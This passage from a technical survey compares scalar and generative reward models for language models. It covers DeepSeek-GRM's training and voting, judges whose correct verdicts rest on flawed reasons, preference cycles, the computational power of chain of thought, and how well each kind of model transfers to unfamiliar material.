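| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles, while Gemma gained 4.9 points on chat and nothing on IFEval. The filtered principles helped both models on both tests, but the filter relied on the correct answers to the test questions. These rows therefore show how much a judge could gain from well-chosen principles. They don't show whether it could find such principles without help. Liu and colleagues concluded that the judge should learn to write better principles and trained it in two stages.

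The first stage is fine-tuning on filtered samples. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each set of responses three times. The researchers discarded any judgement that didn't give the best response the highest score, and any set that the model judged correctly all three times, since it was too easy to add much to training. Because the model never judged some sets correctly, they also produced hinted judgements by telling it which response was best. These sometimes skipped most of the critique, especially on reasoning tasks, as one would expect of post-rationalization. They were still useful on balance, since leaving them out lowered the fine-tuned judge's average over four benchmark scores from 68.8 to 68.0. Leaving out the unhinted judgements lowered it to 67.4.

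The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. If S_j is the judge's score for the response that the label marks as best, the reward for a judgement is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_j > S_i \text{ for every other response } i,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A tie for first place counts as a failure. When there is only one response, its score must be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. A fairly strong KL penalty, rather than an extra reward, keeps the judge's output in the right format. With a weaker penalty, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of question, such as ordinary chat.

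This reward depends only on which response the judge scores higher. Scores of 9 and 8 receive the same reward as scores of 9 and 2, so training does not directly reinforce making the size of the gap meaningful. This matters when the scores are used as graded rewards for a policy.

In use, the judge can score the same responses several times, in a new order each time, and each response's scores are added up. One judgement offers only ten possible scores, but the sum of eight can be anything from 8 to 80, which makes ties rarer. Each judgement also uses its own principles, so the total reflects more points of view.

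Some of these judgements will be poor, so a second "meta" reward model predicts whether each one is correct, and the vote counts only the half it rates most likely to be correct. The meta model is itself scalar, so the generative judge still relies on a scalar model to filter its written judgements.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without voting, the full judge averages 69.9. If it doesn't write principles, the average falls to 67.5, a larger drop than from removing reinforcement learning (68.8) or the filtered samples (68.7). A judge without principles presumably also writes less before it scores, so part of the loss may come from having less text to reason in. The largest drop came from removing about a million ordinary instruction-following examples from the fine-tuning data, which lowered the fine-tuned judge's average from 68.8 to 63.3.

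The researchers concede that DeepSeek-GRM is much slower than a scalar model and still behind on questions with checkable answers.

### One judgement from prompt to reward

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A user asks for a message of at most two sentences telling a landlord that the boiler is broken, and the policy produces three responses:

- Response A reports in two polite sentences that there is no heating or hot water, and asks for a repair today.
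- Response B is warm and thorough but has five sentences.
- Response C reads "Boiler broken. Fix it."

The judge first states its principles: the message must stay within the limit, tell the landlord what he needs to know, and be civil. In its critique, it finds that A does all three, that B breaks the limit, and that C stays within the limit but is rude and doesn't mention that there is no hot water. It gives A 8 points, B 5 and C 5.

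If this happens during the judge's training and the label marks A as best, the judgement earns +1. It would earn −1 if A had tied with another response.

If the judge is scoring responses to train a policy, it writes three more judgements. One gives A, B and C scores of 7, 4 and 6. In another, the judge overlooks the limit and puts B first. The meta model ranks the four judgements and keeps two, the original and the one with 7, 4 and 6. Their scores add up to 15 for A, 9 for B and 11 for C, so B and C no longer tie. GRPO then gives A an advantage of +1.34, B −1.07 and C −0.27, and the policy becomes more likely to write messages like A. The critique's explanation of exactly what was wrong with B and C has no further effect on the policy, because GRPO uses only the numbers.

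### When the verdict is right and the reasons are wrong

All the reinforcement learning methods described so far reward only the judge's verdict, not its reasoning. This is risky when there are only two possible verdicts, because a judge that guesses is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* contrasts this with mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

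That paper measured how often this happens using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the judges' critiques with the human ones. When a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 reached the right verdict, its critique was flawed 44.24% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own critiques were flawed in 26.10% of such cases.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call this spurious correctness. In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly, and the judge correctly prefers the more comforting response but gives its bullet points as the reason. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. On HelpSteer3, the judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B picked the right response 74.7% and 74.1% of the time. Yet 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that missed the real difference between the responses, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.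 A policy trained against RRM-32B deteriorated, while one trained against Qwen3-14B improved.

Gemini 3 Pro had by far the lowest rate in this study, 5.6%. But it also prepared the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, so its result is hard to compare with the others.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks human explanations into separate points and counts how many a judge finds. One request was for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred. The human experts made four points, including that the losing response never named the product and exceeded the limit. o3 found three of them, while o3-mini found none and praised the winner for its emoji and for a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters.

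Even the best models found only about 40% of the points that human annotators wrote down. The models' other reasons may still have been valid, because they earned no credit for points that no annotator had written down.

Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, this training cut the share of the points humans raised that the judge also found from 25.1% to 21.1%, and raised the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other from 17.76% to 61.97%. The researchers suspect that the judge often picks a winner first and then looks for something to praise. Comparing the judge's reasons with human ones can't settle this, because a judge could list every point humans raised and still have chosen on other grounds. A more direct test would be to change the written reasoning and see whether the verdict changes.

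One remedy is to reward good reasons as well as correct verdicts. Lai and colleagues reward a judgement only if its verdict is correct and its reasons match the reference. When their 14-billion-parameter judge was trained on verdicts alone, 46.9% of its correct verdicts had poor reasons. The stricter reward lowered this to 29.2%. Wang and colleagues multiply a score for the reasons by the reward for the verdict. Compared with rewarding verdicts alone, this raised their larger judge's score from 84.9 to 87.1 on RM-Bench and from 75.7 to 82.0 on JudgeBench. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. The better reasoning carried over only weakly to creative writing, where the judge found 25.3% of the points humans made, up from 23.9% before training.

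These methods need reference explanations, and few datasets contain any. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses human explanations where they exist and, for the remaining data, trains a scalar model to predict the score for the judge's reasons. The scalar model has to keep learning while the judge trains, because the judge's critiques change and a fixed model becomes less accurate at scoring them.

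Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to comparing a judge's reasons with a reference, because good reasons can differ from the reference and bad ones can resemble it. Their method, DeCert, checks whether the judge's claims are true and follow from one another (soundness), whether they address the important differences between the responses (coverage), and whether they are enough to justify the verdict (decision support). The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so a high score on one check can't easily make up for a very low score on another.

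Decision support assumes the worst about anything the judge left out. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and tone 0.3, and each comparison is scored from −1 (B is much better) to +1 (A is much better). If a judge chooses A but shows only that A has a much better tone, B could still be much more accurate. The worst case for A is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the reasons don't establish the verdict. If the judge had instead shown only that A is much more accurate, the worst case would be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and A would win whatever the tone.

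Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgements for each pair of responses and used the scores to choose examples for fine-tuning and DPO. When all eight verdicts were correct, they trained the judge to prefer the best-supported judgement to the worst. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge trained this way scored 76.2 on RM-Bench and 52.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5 and 48.3 for a judge trained on the same source data using verdicts alone.

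It isn't clear that checking reasons without a reference is more reliable than checking them with one. In a small test reported in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each of 49 critiques was sound. It was right about 73% of the time when asked directly, and about 92% of the time when it compared the critiques' main points with those of a human critique. DeCert's questions are narrower than that test's, which may make them easier to answer. Sun and colleagues report that their judge scored higher on benchmarks than an R-Align judge built on the same base model, but the two judges were trained on different data.

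## What a written judgement can represent that one number cannot

People who call generative reward models more flexible than scalar ones may mean that a generative model can compare a response with other responses, apply criteria supplied at the time of judging, give varied judgements of the same case, or work through intermediate steps before reaching a judgement. Only working through steps requires the model to generate anything, and even those steps don't have to be text.

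### Comparing a response with its rivals

A pointwise scalar model scores each response without seeing the others, so its scores always put the responses in a single order. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. People's preferences don't always work like this. Suppose three answers rank differently on three qualities:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
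| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Warmth | C | A | B |

Someone who picks whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly attributes cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons.

Suppose that labelers choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry scores start out equal, the model predicts 50% for every pair. The labels for A and B push A's score up in proportion to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the labels for C and A push it down equally. The same is true for B and C, so no score moves. The loss has no other minimum, apart from adding the same amount to all three scores, so the best fit predicts 50% for every pair however many labels there are. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as for guessing, while a model that predicted 70% for each pair would have a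 loss of 0.611.

A model that reads both responses together can learn the 70%. PairRM, for example, is a classifier that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs a preference without generating any text. An answer-only judge can represent the cycle in the same way. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Comparing every pair among 32 responses takes 496 comparisons, while a scalar model needs 32 scores.

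Zhang and colleagues show that a model can represent cycles even if it reads each response separately. Their model outputs a vector for each response instead of a single number. In the simplest version the vector has two entries, (a, b), and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Three vectors of length 1, pointing 120° apart, form a cycle in which each response beats the next with 70% probability (log-odds of 0.87). If b is the same constant for every response, the formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' values of a, so the model becomes an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

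The team tested this on four datasets of constructed cycles among qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The vector model predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. A single ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, or 67%. The test reused the training dataset with different pairings, so it shows that the vector model can represent cycles but not that it can predict them for new responses.

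*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies to reward models a result from game theory that any pattern of preferences splits into a part that scores can express and a cyclic part that averages out to zero. In the 70% example, A's log-odds are +0.85 against B and −0.85 against C. These average to zero, so a score can't capture any of the pattern. The paper's model outputs both a score and a vector. The score helps when a fourth answer beats A, B and C, which two-entry vectors can't represent alongside the cycle. This model improved on the earlier ones by 1.23% on RewardBench 2 with a 2-billion-parameter base, which suggests that cycles matter little for that benchmark.

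Mahan and colleagues base their theoretical case for generative reward models on the same limitation. The log-odds of beating a fixed reference response can serve as the reward, so training needs only the preference probability. A language model can estimate that probability directly, without assuming that each response has its own score. They call this approach "strictly more general", which is right because such a judge can match any Bradley-Terry model and also represent the cycle.

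But the argument supports modelling the probability directly, whether or not the judge writes anything, so it applies equally to PairRM. Modelling the probability directly also allows new errors. In a Bradley-Terry model, the chances that A beats B and that B beats A always add up to 100%, but a pairwise judge may change its verdict when the responses swap places. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a generative judge called RewardAnything-8B on JudgeBench. It was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

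### Criteria supplied at the time of judging

Suppose 60% of people always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. A Bradley-Terry model trained on everyone's labels scores short answers higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. This gap reflects the disagreement, but training a policy can magnify it. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. A policy that initially wrote short and long answers equally often would end up writing short ones about 98% of the time, even for the people who prefer long ones.

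A generative judge trained on the same labels has the same problem. Mahan and colleagues train their answer-only judge to predict the label, so at best it gives short answers a probability of 60%, as the Bradley-Terry model does. A reasoning judge that receives +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one may represent the disagreement even less well. Its average reward is 0.2 if it always chooses the short answer, but only 0.04 if it does so 60% of the time, so reinforcement learning favours a judge that always chooses the majority's answer.

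The judge also can't tell from such labels that there are two groups. The same 60% would appear if everyone were undecided and chose the short answer six times out of ten. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise labels from people with differing preferences can't identify the underlying groups, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. One person's ranking of several answers can show whether they consistently prefer short ones. OpenAI's contractors produced such rankings for InstructGPT, but the loss treated each ranking as a set of separate pairs.

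The judge therefore needs to be told whose preference to apply. A generative judge can take an instruction such as "this user wants detailed answers" without further training, although it may not follow the instruction well. A scalar model can take the same sentence as input, but ordinary preference data do little to train it to adjust its score accordingly.

*RLBFF* shows that a model can learn to apply stated criteria without writing out any reasoning. The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, began with feedback that people had written about individual responses. A language model extracted yes-or-no principles from it, such as whether the code is readable. Wang and colleagues kept a principle only when all the annotators had made a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to read a prompt, one response and one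 principle, and to answer Yes or No. The reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}).$$

If the model gives Yes a probability of 90% and No a probability of 10%, the reward is log 9, or about 2.2. Wang and colleagues call this a scalar model because it takes only one token's worth of computation. But it uses the language model's ordinary output layer, so it works like an answer-only judge that rates one response at a time. They also trained a reasoning version and compared both with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses.

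| Model | PrincipleBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 89.5 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or No to a principle | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Reasoning, then Yes or No | 83.8 | 86.2 | 81.4 |

PrincipleBench, the team's own test, contains 487 pairs in which one response satisfies a stated principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other doesn't. The reasoning version did worst on it, although it did best on the two benchmarks that mostly test correctness. Wang and colleagues suspect that its earlier training on mathematics and coding makes it overemphasize correctness. The reasoning version is also built on a different model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, so the reasoning may not be the only cause.

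PrincipleBench is a weak test of whether a model follows instructions. The Bradley-Terry model scores 89.5 without being given the principle, so the response that satisfies the principle must usually also be the better one overall. A stronger test would use principles that conflict with overall quality, such as favoring the shorter answer when the longer one is more helpful.

On the other two benchmarks, the researchers chose a suitable principle for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for everything instead, the one-token model's score on JudgeBench fell from 76.3 to 70.9, only 2 points above the Bradley-Terry model's. Most of its advantage on JudgeBench therefore depended on the researchers picking the right principle. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* concludes that criteria fixed in advance suit tasks with clear rules, such as writing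 database queries, but not role-play or open conversation, where it's hard to predict what will matter. A judge that writes its own principles for each case, as DeepSeek-GRM does, avoids this problem if it can write good ones.

Scalar models with several outputs offer another way to adjust the criteria. ArmoRM scores verbosity separately, so in principle one user could give length a positive weight and another a negative one. Huang and colleagues point out that such models still add everything up into one score, which rules out cycles for any fixed set of weights. Adding the scores causes this limitation. If a program instead chose the answer that scored higher on more qualities, separate scores for accuracy, clarity and warmth would reproduce the cycle in the table.

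### Varied judgements of the same response

A single score also can't distinguish a response that everyone finds decent from one that divides people. A response that everyone rates 6 out of 10 has the same average as one that 60% of people rate 8 and 40% rate 3.

One solution is to have the model output a whole distribution of ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that does this in a single pass, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible rating. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

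$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s} p_A(s) \sum_{t<s} p_B(t).$$

With continuous ratings, the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response's rating distribution has the same shape and only its position varies. A more flexible distribution can have two peaks, one for people who like a response and one for those who don't.

This shows that people disagree, but not which people hold which view. Suppose everyone gives an 8 to answers of the length they prefer and a 3 to the others. Short answers then get an 8 from 60% of people, and long answers from the other 40%. If the model learned these ratings exactly, the formula would give short answers a 36% chance of winning (0.6 × 0.6) and long answers a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4), with a tie the remaining 48% of the time. In fact nobody is indifferent, and short answers win 60% of the time. The formula is wrong because it draws the two ratings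 independently, when the people who like short answers are the same people who dislike long ones.

Sampling a reasoning judge several times can produce different verdicts, each with its own reasons. One might favour the short answer because the user seems to be in a hurry, and another might favour the long answer because it covers an important exception. A person can learn more from these reasons than from a distribution of ratings. But the proportion of verdicts favouring each answer needn't match the proportion of real people who prefer it. As the arithmetic above shows, rewarding correct verdicts pushes a judge towards choosing the short answer every time, so the verdicts may vary less as the judge becomes more accurate. Voting then hides any remaining variety by keeping only the majority verdict.

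### Working through steps before the verdict

The strongest theoretical argument for generating text is that it lets a model do more computation in sequence. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all of these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens in parallel, so a longer input gets more computation but no more sequential steps. When the model generates text, each new token passes through all the layers again and can build on the tokens before it. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the network's depth limits the number of serial computations when no steps are generated, while T generated steps raise the limit to T.

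For example, suppose a coin is under one of five cups, a puzzle lists 500 swaps, and a response says that the coin ends up under cup 3. A reasoning judge can write down the coin's position after each swap, which makes every step easy. A judge that must answer at once has to process the whole list in a fixed number of layers. Computer scientists widely conjecture that no fixed-depth transformer can solve this kind of problem for lists of every length.

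*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this power grows with the number of generated steps. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects these and later results. In the table, TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of simple gates can solve.

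| Generated steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Among others, any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The length of the reasoning therefore matters. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the base-2 logarithm of the length is about 10, so the theory suggests that a brief comment on a long program adds little computing power. The judge has to write enough to follow what the program does.

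These results are limited evidence about real judges. They describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, which training may not find. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, while a real model may have enough layers for the inputs it receives. Multiplication is in TC⁰, for instance, so in principle a scalar model could check a 15% tip in a single pass. How much generated steps add isn't fully settled. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with generated steps are known to be strictly more powerful than those without, but it's still an open question whether TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, as most researchers believe.

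The extra steps don't have to be text either. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) studies looped models, which feed their internal states back into the network instead of writing tokens. A looped model can do many parts of a calculation at once. Combining 1,024 items in pairs takes 1,023 operations, which a model might have to write out one by one, but a large enough looped model could do them in 10 rounds. A scalar layer could then compute a score from the final state, so the judge would gain extra steps without writing anything. Text has one theoretical advantage, because sampling lets a model represent some probability distributions that a looped model without randomness can't.

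### Turning the judgement back into a reward

GRPO uses only a number from a written judgement, and DPO uses only an order. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) conclude in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order and doesn't need accurate preference probabilities. If the true rewards of three responses are 3, 2 and 1, a model that scores them 9, 4 and 1 still picks the best one.

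This is a good reply if the reward model only selects the best response. It's less complete for training a policy, because the gaps between scores also matter. GRPO gives the middle response an advantage of zero when the scores are 3, 2 and 1, but −0.20 when they are 9, 4 and 1. The argument also assumes that a correct order exists, and there isn't one when preferences form a cycle. A pairwise judge can represent the cycle, but the cycle is lost if its verdicts are turned into rewards by comparing each response with a fixed reference. With C as the reference, B gets a higher reward than A, although 70% of labelers prefer A to B.

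Written reasoning can still improve the number. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* reports an experiment that separates the benefit of generating reasoning from the way the judge expresses its score. A scalar layer, trained to read exactly the text that a generative judge produced before writing its score, ranked the responses much better than the written scores did. So even when written reasoning helps a judge, writing the final score as text can lose useful information.

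Their full method, LatentRM, trains the reasoning and the scalar layer together. The researchers compared it with ordinary scalar and generative models built on the same 4-billion-parameter base and trained on the same data. They measured Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On test material similar to the training data, LatentRM averaged 0.712, the scalar model 0.673 and the generative model 0.588. On mathematics, LatentRM scored 0.685 and the scalar model 0.606.

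The remaining advantage therefore comes mostly from the reasoning, not the form of the verdict. Generating text lets a judge take more steps when a problem needs them and choose criteria that nobody specified in advance. Neither ability helps with every judgement. On safety, where recognizing a harmful answer may take little reasoning, the ordinary scalar model scored 0.929 and LatentRM scored 0.850.

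## Which kind of model judges unfamiliar material better

A reward model often has to judge responses unlike the ones it learned from, because the policy's writing changes during training and users ask about subjects the preference data never covered. Researchers therefore test reward models both on material that resembles the training data (in-distribution) and on material that doesn't (out-of-distribution). The most useful experiments train a scalar model and a generative judge from the same base model on the same preference pairs.

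### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Mahan and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind in October 2024. They trained four models from the same base on 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback: a scalar model, the pairwise classifier PairRM, an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge. All four scored 73 to 74% on new pairs from UltraFeedback. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% and the answer-only judge 78.9%, and both beat the scalar model and PairRM.

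The reasoning judge's lead over the answer-only judge came mainly from safety questions, where it scored 91.0% and the best model that didn't reason scored 81.8%. But the reasoning judge also took a majority vote over 32 attempts, which added 3.8 points on RewardBench. With a single attempt, it would have scored about 78%, no better than the answer-only judge.

A language model produced UltraFeedback's labels, so the 73 to 74% measures how well each reward model predicts another model's preferences rather than people's. The comparison between forms is still fair, because all four learned from the same labels.

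Training the same kinds of model on UltraInteract, a dataset of solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, produced much larger differences. On new pairs from UltraInteract, the models that didn't reason scored about 94% and the reasoning judge scored 90.2%. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the scalar model did worse than guessing. The answer-only judge scored 70.8%, less than the 76.6% the base model scored when prompted to reason without any training as a judge. The trained reasoning judge scored 87.2%. Voting added only about 5 points, so the reasoning judge would still have scored clearly higher than the others with a single attempt.

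Narrow training also lowered the reasoning judge's score on the rest of RewardBench, to 75.0% from 78.0% for the untrained judge. The models that didn't reason transferred poorly to these questions too.

### The same pattern without any reasoning

Wang and colleagues, who built GRAM, found a similar trade-off between models that write no reasoning. As baselines, they trained a scalar model and an answer-only judge on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested both on new pairs from the same collection, on RewardBench, and on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

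| Base model | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 8B | Answer-only judge | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3B | Scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3B | Answer-only judge | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

At both sizes, the scalar model scores 2.5 to 3 points higher than the judge on familiar material and about 6 points lower on RewardBench. With the 8-billion-parameter base, the judge leads in all four RewardBench categories, by 4.7 to 7.9 points, so its overall lead doesn't come from a single category.

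The judge also has the advantage of reading the two responses together, but Mahan and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. PairRM also reads both responses, but it did worse on RewardBench than their answer-only judge.

In the matched comparison behind LatentRM, the ordinary scalar model also ordered familiar responses better than the generative one did. But the trade-off can be avoided. With the 8-billion-parameter base, the full GRAM method, which first learns from unlabelled pairs of responses, beat the ordinary scalar model on both Unified-Feedback and RewardBench, scoring 70.4 and 85.1.

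Training a reward model on unlabelled text first can also make a subject more familiar to it. Wang and colleagues trained reward models to judge summaries, using only 5,000 labelled examples. Accuracy was 56.5% without a first stage on unlabelled text, 67.4% after a first stage on 100,000 unlabelled pairs that contained no summaries, and 74.7% after one that used only summaries.

### DeepSeek's matched models

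Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek compared more kinds of reward model at a larger size. They built DeepSeek-GRM and four alternatives from Gemma-2-27B, using the same preference data as far as each kind allowed. One alternative writes a critique and then produces its score with a scalar layer. Another is a conventional reasoning judge that picks the better of two responses.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, verifiable answers | RMB | Average |
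|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise classifier | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| Critique, then scalar score | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Pairwise reasoning judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

DeepSeek-GRM has the highest average, but the pairwise reasoning judge, which went through the same two training stages, has the lowest. So writing out a judgement doesn't guarantee better results. The scalar model is also the best of the five on both halves of PPE, including the human votes.

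The largest gap on PPE's verifiable answers is in programming, where the scalar model scored 68.8 and DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1, about the same as guessing. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer as a reference, its programming score rose to 86.6. It could compare a program with a correct one, but couldn't tell which program was correct without that reference. They suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of correct solutions, while a generative judge needs stronger reasoning to check them.

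On RMB, the scalar model was weak at judging harmfulness. It scored 83.0 at picking the more helpful of two responses, compared with 80.5 for DeepSeek-GRM, but 51.0 at picking the less harmful one, compared with 76.1 for DeepSeek-GRM.

DeepSeek-GRM's lead in the overall average may come from an error in the paper. The paper gives RewardBench totals of 81.7 for the scalar model and 87.1 for the pairwise classifier, but their scores in the four categories average 87.1 and 81.7 respectively. Either the totals or the category scores appear to be swapped. If the totals are swapped, the scalar model's overall average is 70.0 and DeepSeek-GRM has no lead. If the category scores are swapped, the published averages stand, and the scalar model's safety score would be 52.3 instead of 75.7. The lower score fits its poor result on harmfulness in RMB somewhat better, but this is weak evidence that the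 category scores are the ones swapped.

The training data didn't match completely either, because DeepSeek-GRM also learned from about a million general instruction-following examples. Without these, the version from its first training stage scored 63.2 on RMB, down from 67.0 but still well above the scalar model's 57.9, so the extra data probably explain only part of the lead there.

In the ReaLMistake test, models judge whether a single response contains an error, which avoids the difference between reading one response and reading two. Its measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen sound response above a randomly chosen flawed one. DeepSeek-GRM scored 72.2%, the scalar model 69.3%, and Gemma-2-27B without training as a judge 65.8%.

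### When an attractive style points the wrong way

The wrong answer has the more attractive style in RM-Bench's hard setting, and the correct answer has it in the easy setting. In Chen and colleagues' results for RM-R1, scalar models scored higher on the easy cases and reasoning judges scored higher on the hard ones.

A lead on easy cases may reflect a preference for style. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer 1 point more for its content, but adds 1.5 points to whichever answer has the more attractive style. In the easy setting, where the correct answer has that style, it wins by 2.5 points. In the hard setting, where the wrong answer has it, the correct answer loses by 0.5. A judge that ignored style and sometimes misread the content would do worse on the easy cases and better on the hard ones.

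The models in that comparison had different base models and training data, so the comparison can't show that the scalar form causes the weakness. Skywork-Reward-V2's strong result in the hard setting suggests that the training data does. In the data used to train earlier scalar models, better answers may have tended to have a more attractive style.

### New wording and new subjects

Material can be unfamiliar because its wording is new or because its subject is new. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested these cases separately, comparing scalar models with implicit reward models. An implicit reward model is a language model trained with the DPO loss. It has no scalar layer and writes no judgement. Its score for a response is β log(π/π_ref), which depends on the probability the model assigns to each word of the response.

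The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To test new wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. They tested the models on new subjects with questions about mathematics and code.

| Test material | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
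| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The scalar models did better with new wording, while the implicit models did better with new subjects. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement with a statement to four expressing disagreement. When they paraphrased the sentences, the scalar models were right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

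Razin and colleagues explain the difference by working out how one training example changes the score of another response. Let h be the list of numbers with which the network represents a prompt and response, with h⁺ for the chosen response and h⁻ for the rejected one. If training adjusts only the scalar layer, the score of a new response with representation h̄ changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta\, g \,\langle \bar h,\; h^{+} - h^{-} \rangle, \qquad g = \sigma\big(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)\big).$$

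Here η is the learning rate, and g is the force from the Bradley-Terry loss. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose h⁺ is (1, 0) and h⁻ is (0, 1). A paraphrase of the chosen response uses different words, but the network might represent it similarly, as (0.9, 0.1). This gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its score rises almost as much as the original's. A good answer on a new subject might instead have the representation (0.5, 0.5), in which case training on this example doesn't change its score. If the representation is (0.2, 0.8), the result is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and training lowers the good answer's score. This may be why a scalar model did worse than guessing in Mahan and colleagues' experiment.

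For an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the two responses use the same words. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the score of a paraphrase, even if the network represents both in nearly the same way. The derivation assumes that the representations stay fixed during training, but the predicted pattern still appeared in the experiments, where they changed.

Razin and colleagues also tested generative judges that answer only Yes or No to whether a response is good, and these handled rewording about as well as the scalar models did. Like an implicit reward model, such a judge is a language model with its original output layer, but its score is the probability of its verdict rather than the probability of the response. So the implicit reward model's sensitivity to wording comes from using the response's probability as the score.

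The same paper shows that a scalar model trained on one subject can judge other subjects badly. Scalar models trained only on mathematics scored 97.1% on similar problems and 98.8% on a separate set of mathematics questions, but 50.5% on chat and code.

### Why generative judges might transfer better

One explanation is that a generative judge keeps more of the language model's existing knowledge. A scalar model gets a new, untrained layer, and fitting the network to it may damage knowledge that the preference data don't cover. If so, protecting that knowledge during training should help scalar models judge unfamiliar material.

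Wang and colleagues tried two ways of protecting it. Adding a loss for generating text raised the 8-billion-parameter scalar model's RewardBench score from 74.1 to 77.4, but lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's from 72.8 to 71.2. Keeping some of the network's weights fixed raised the larger model's score by 0.8 points and lowered the smaller one's by 2.3. No protected scalar model scored as high as the ordinary answer-only judge, so this explanation has only weak support.

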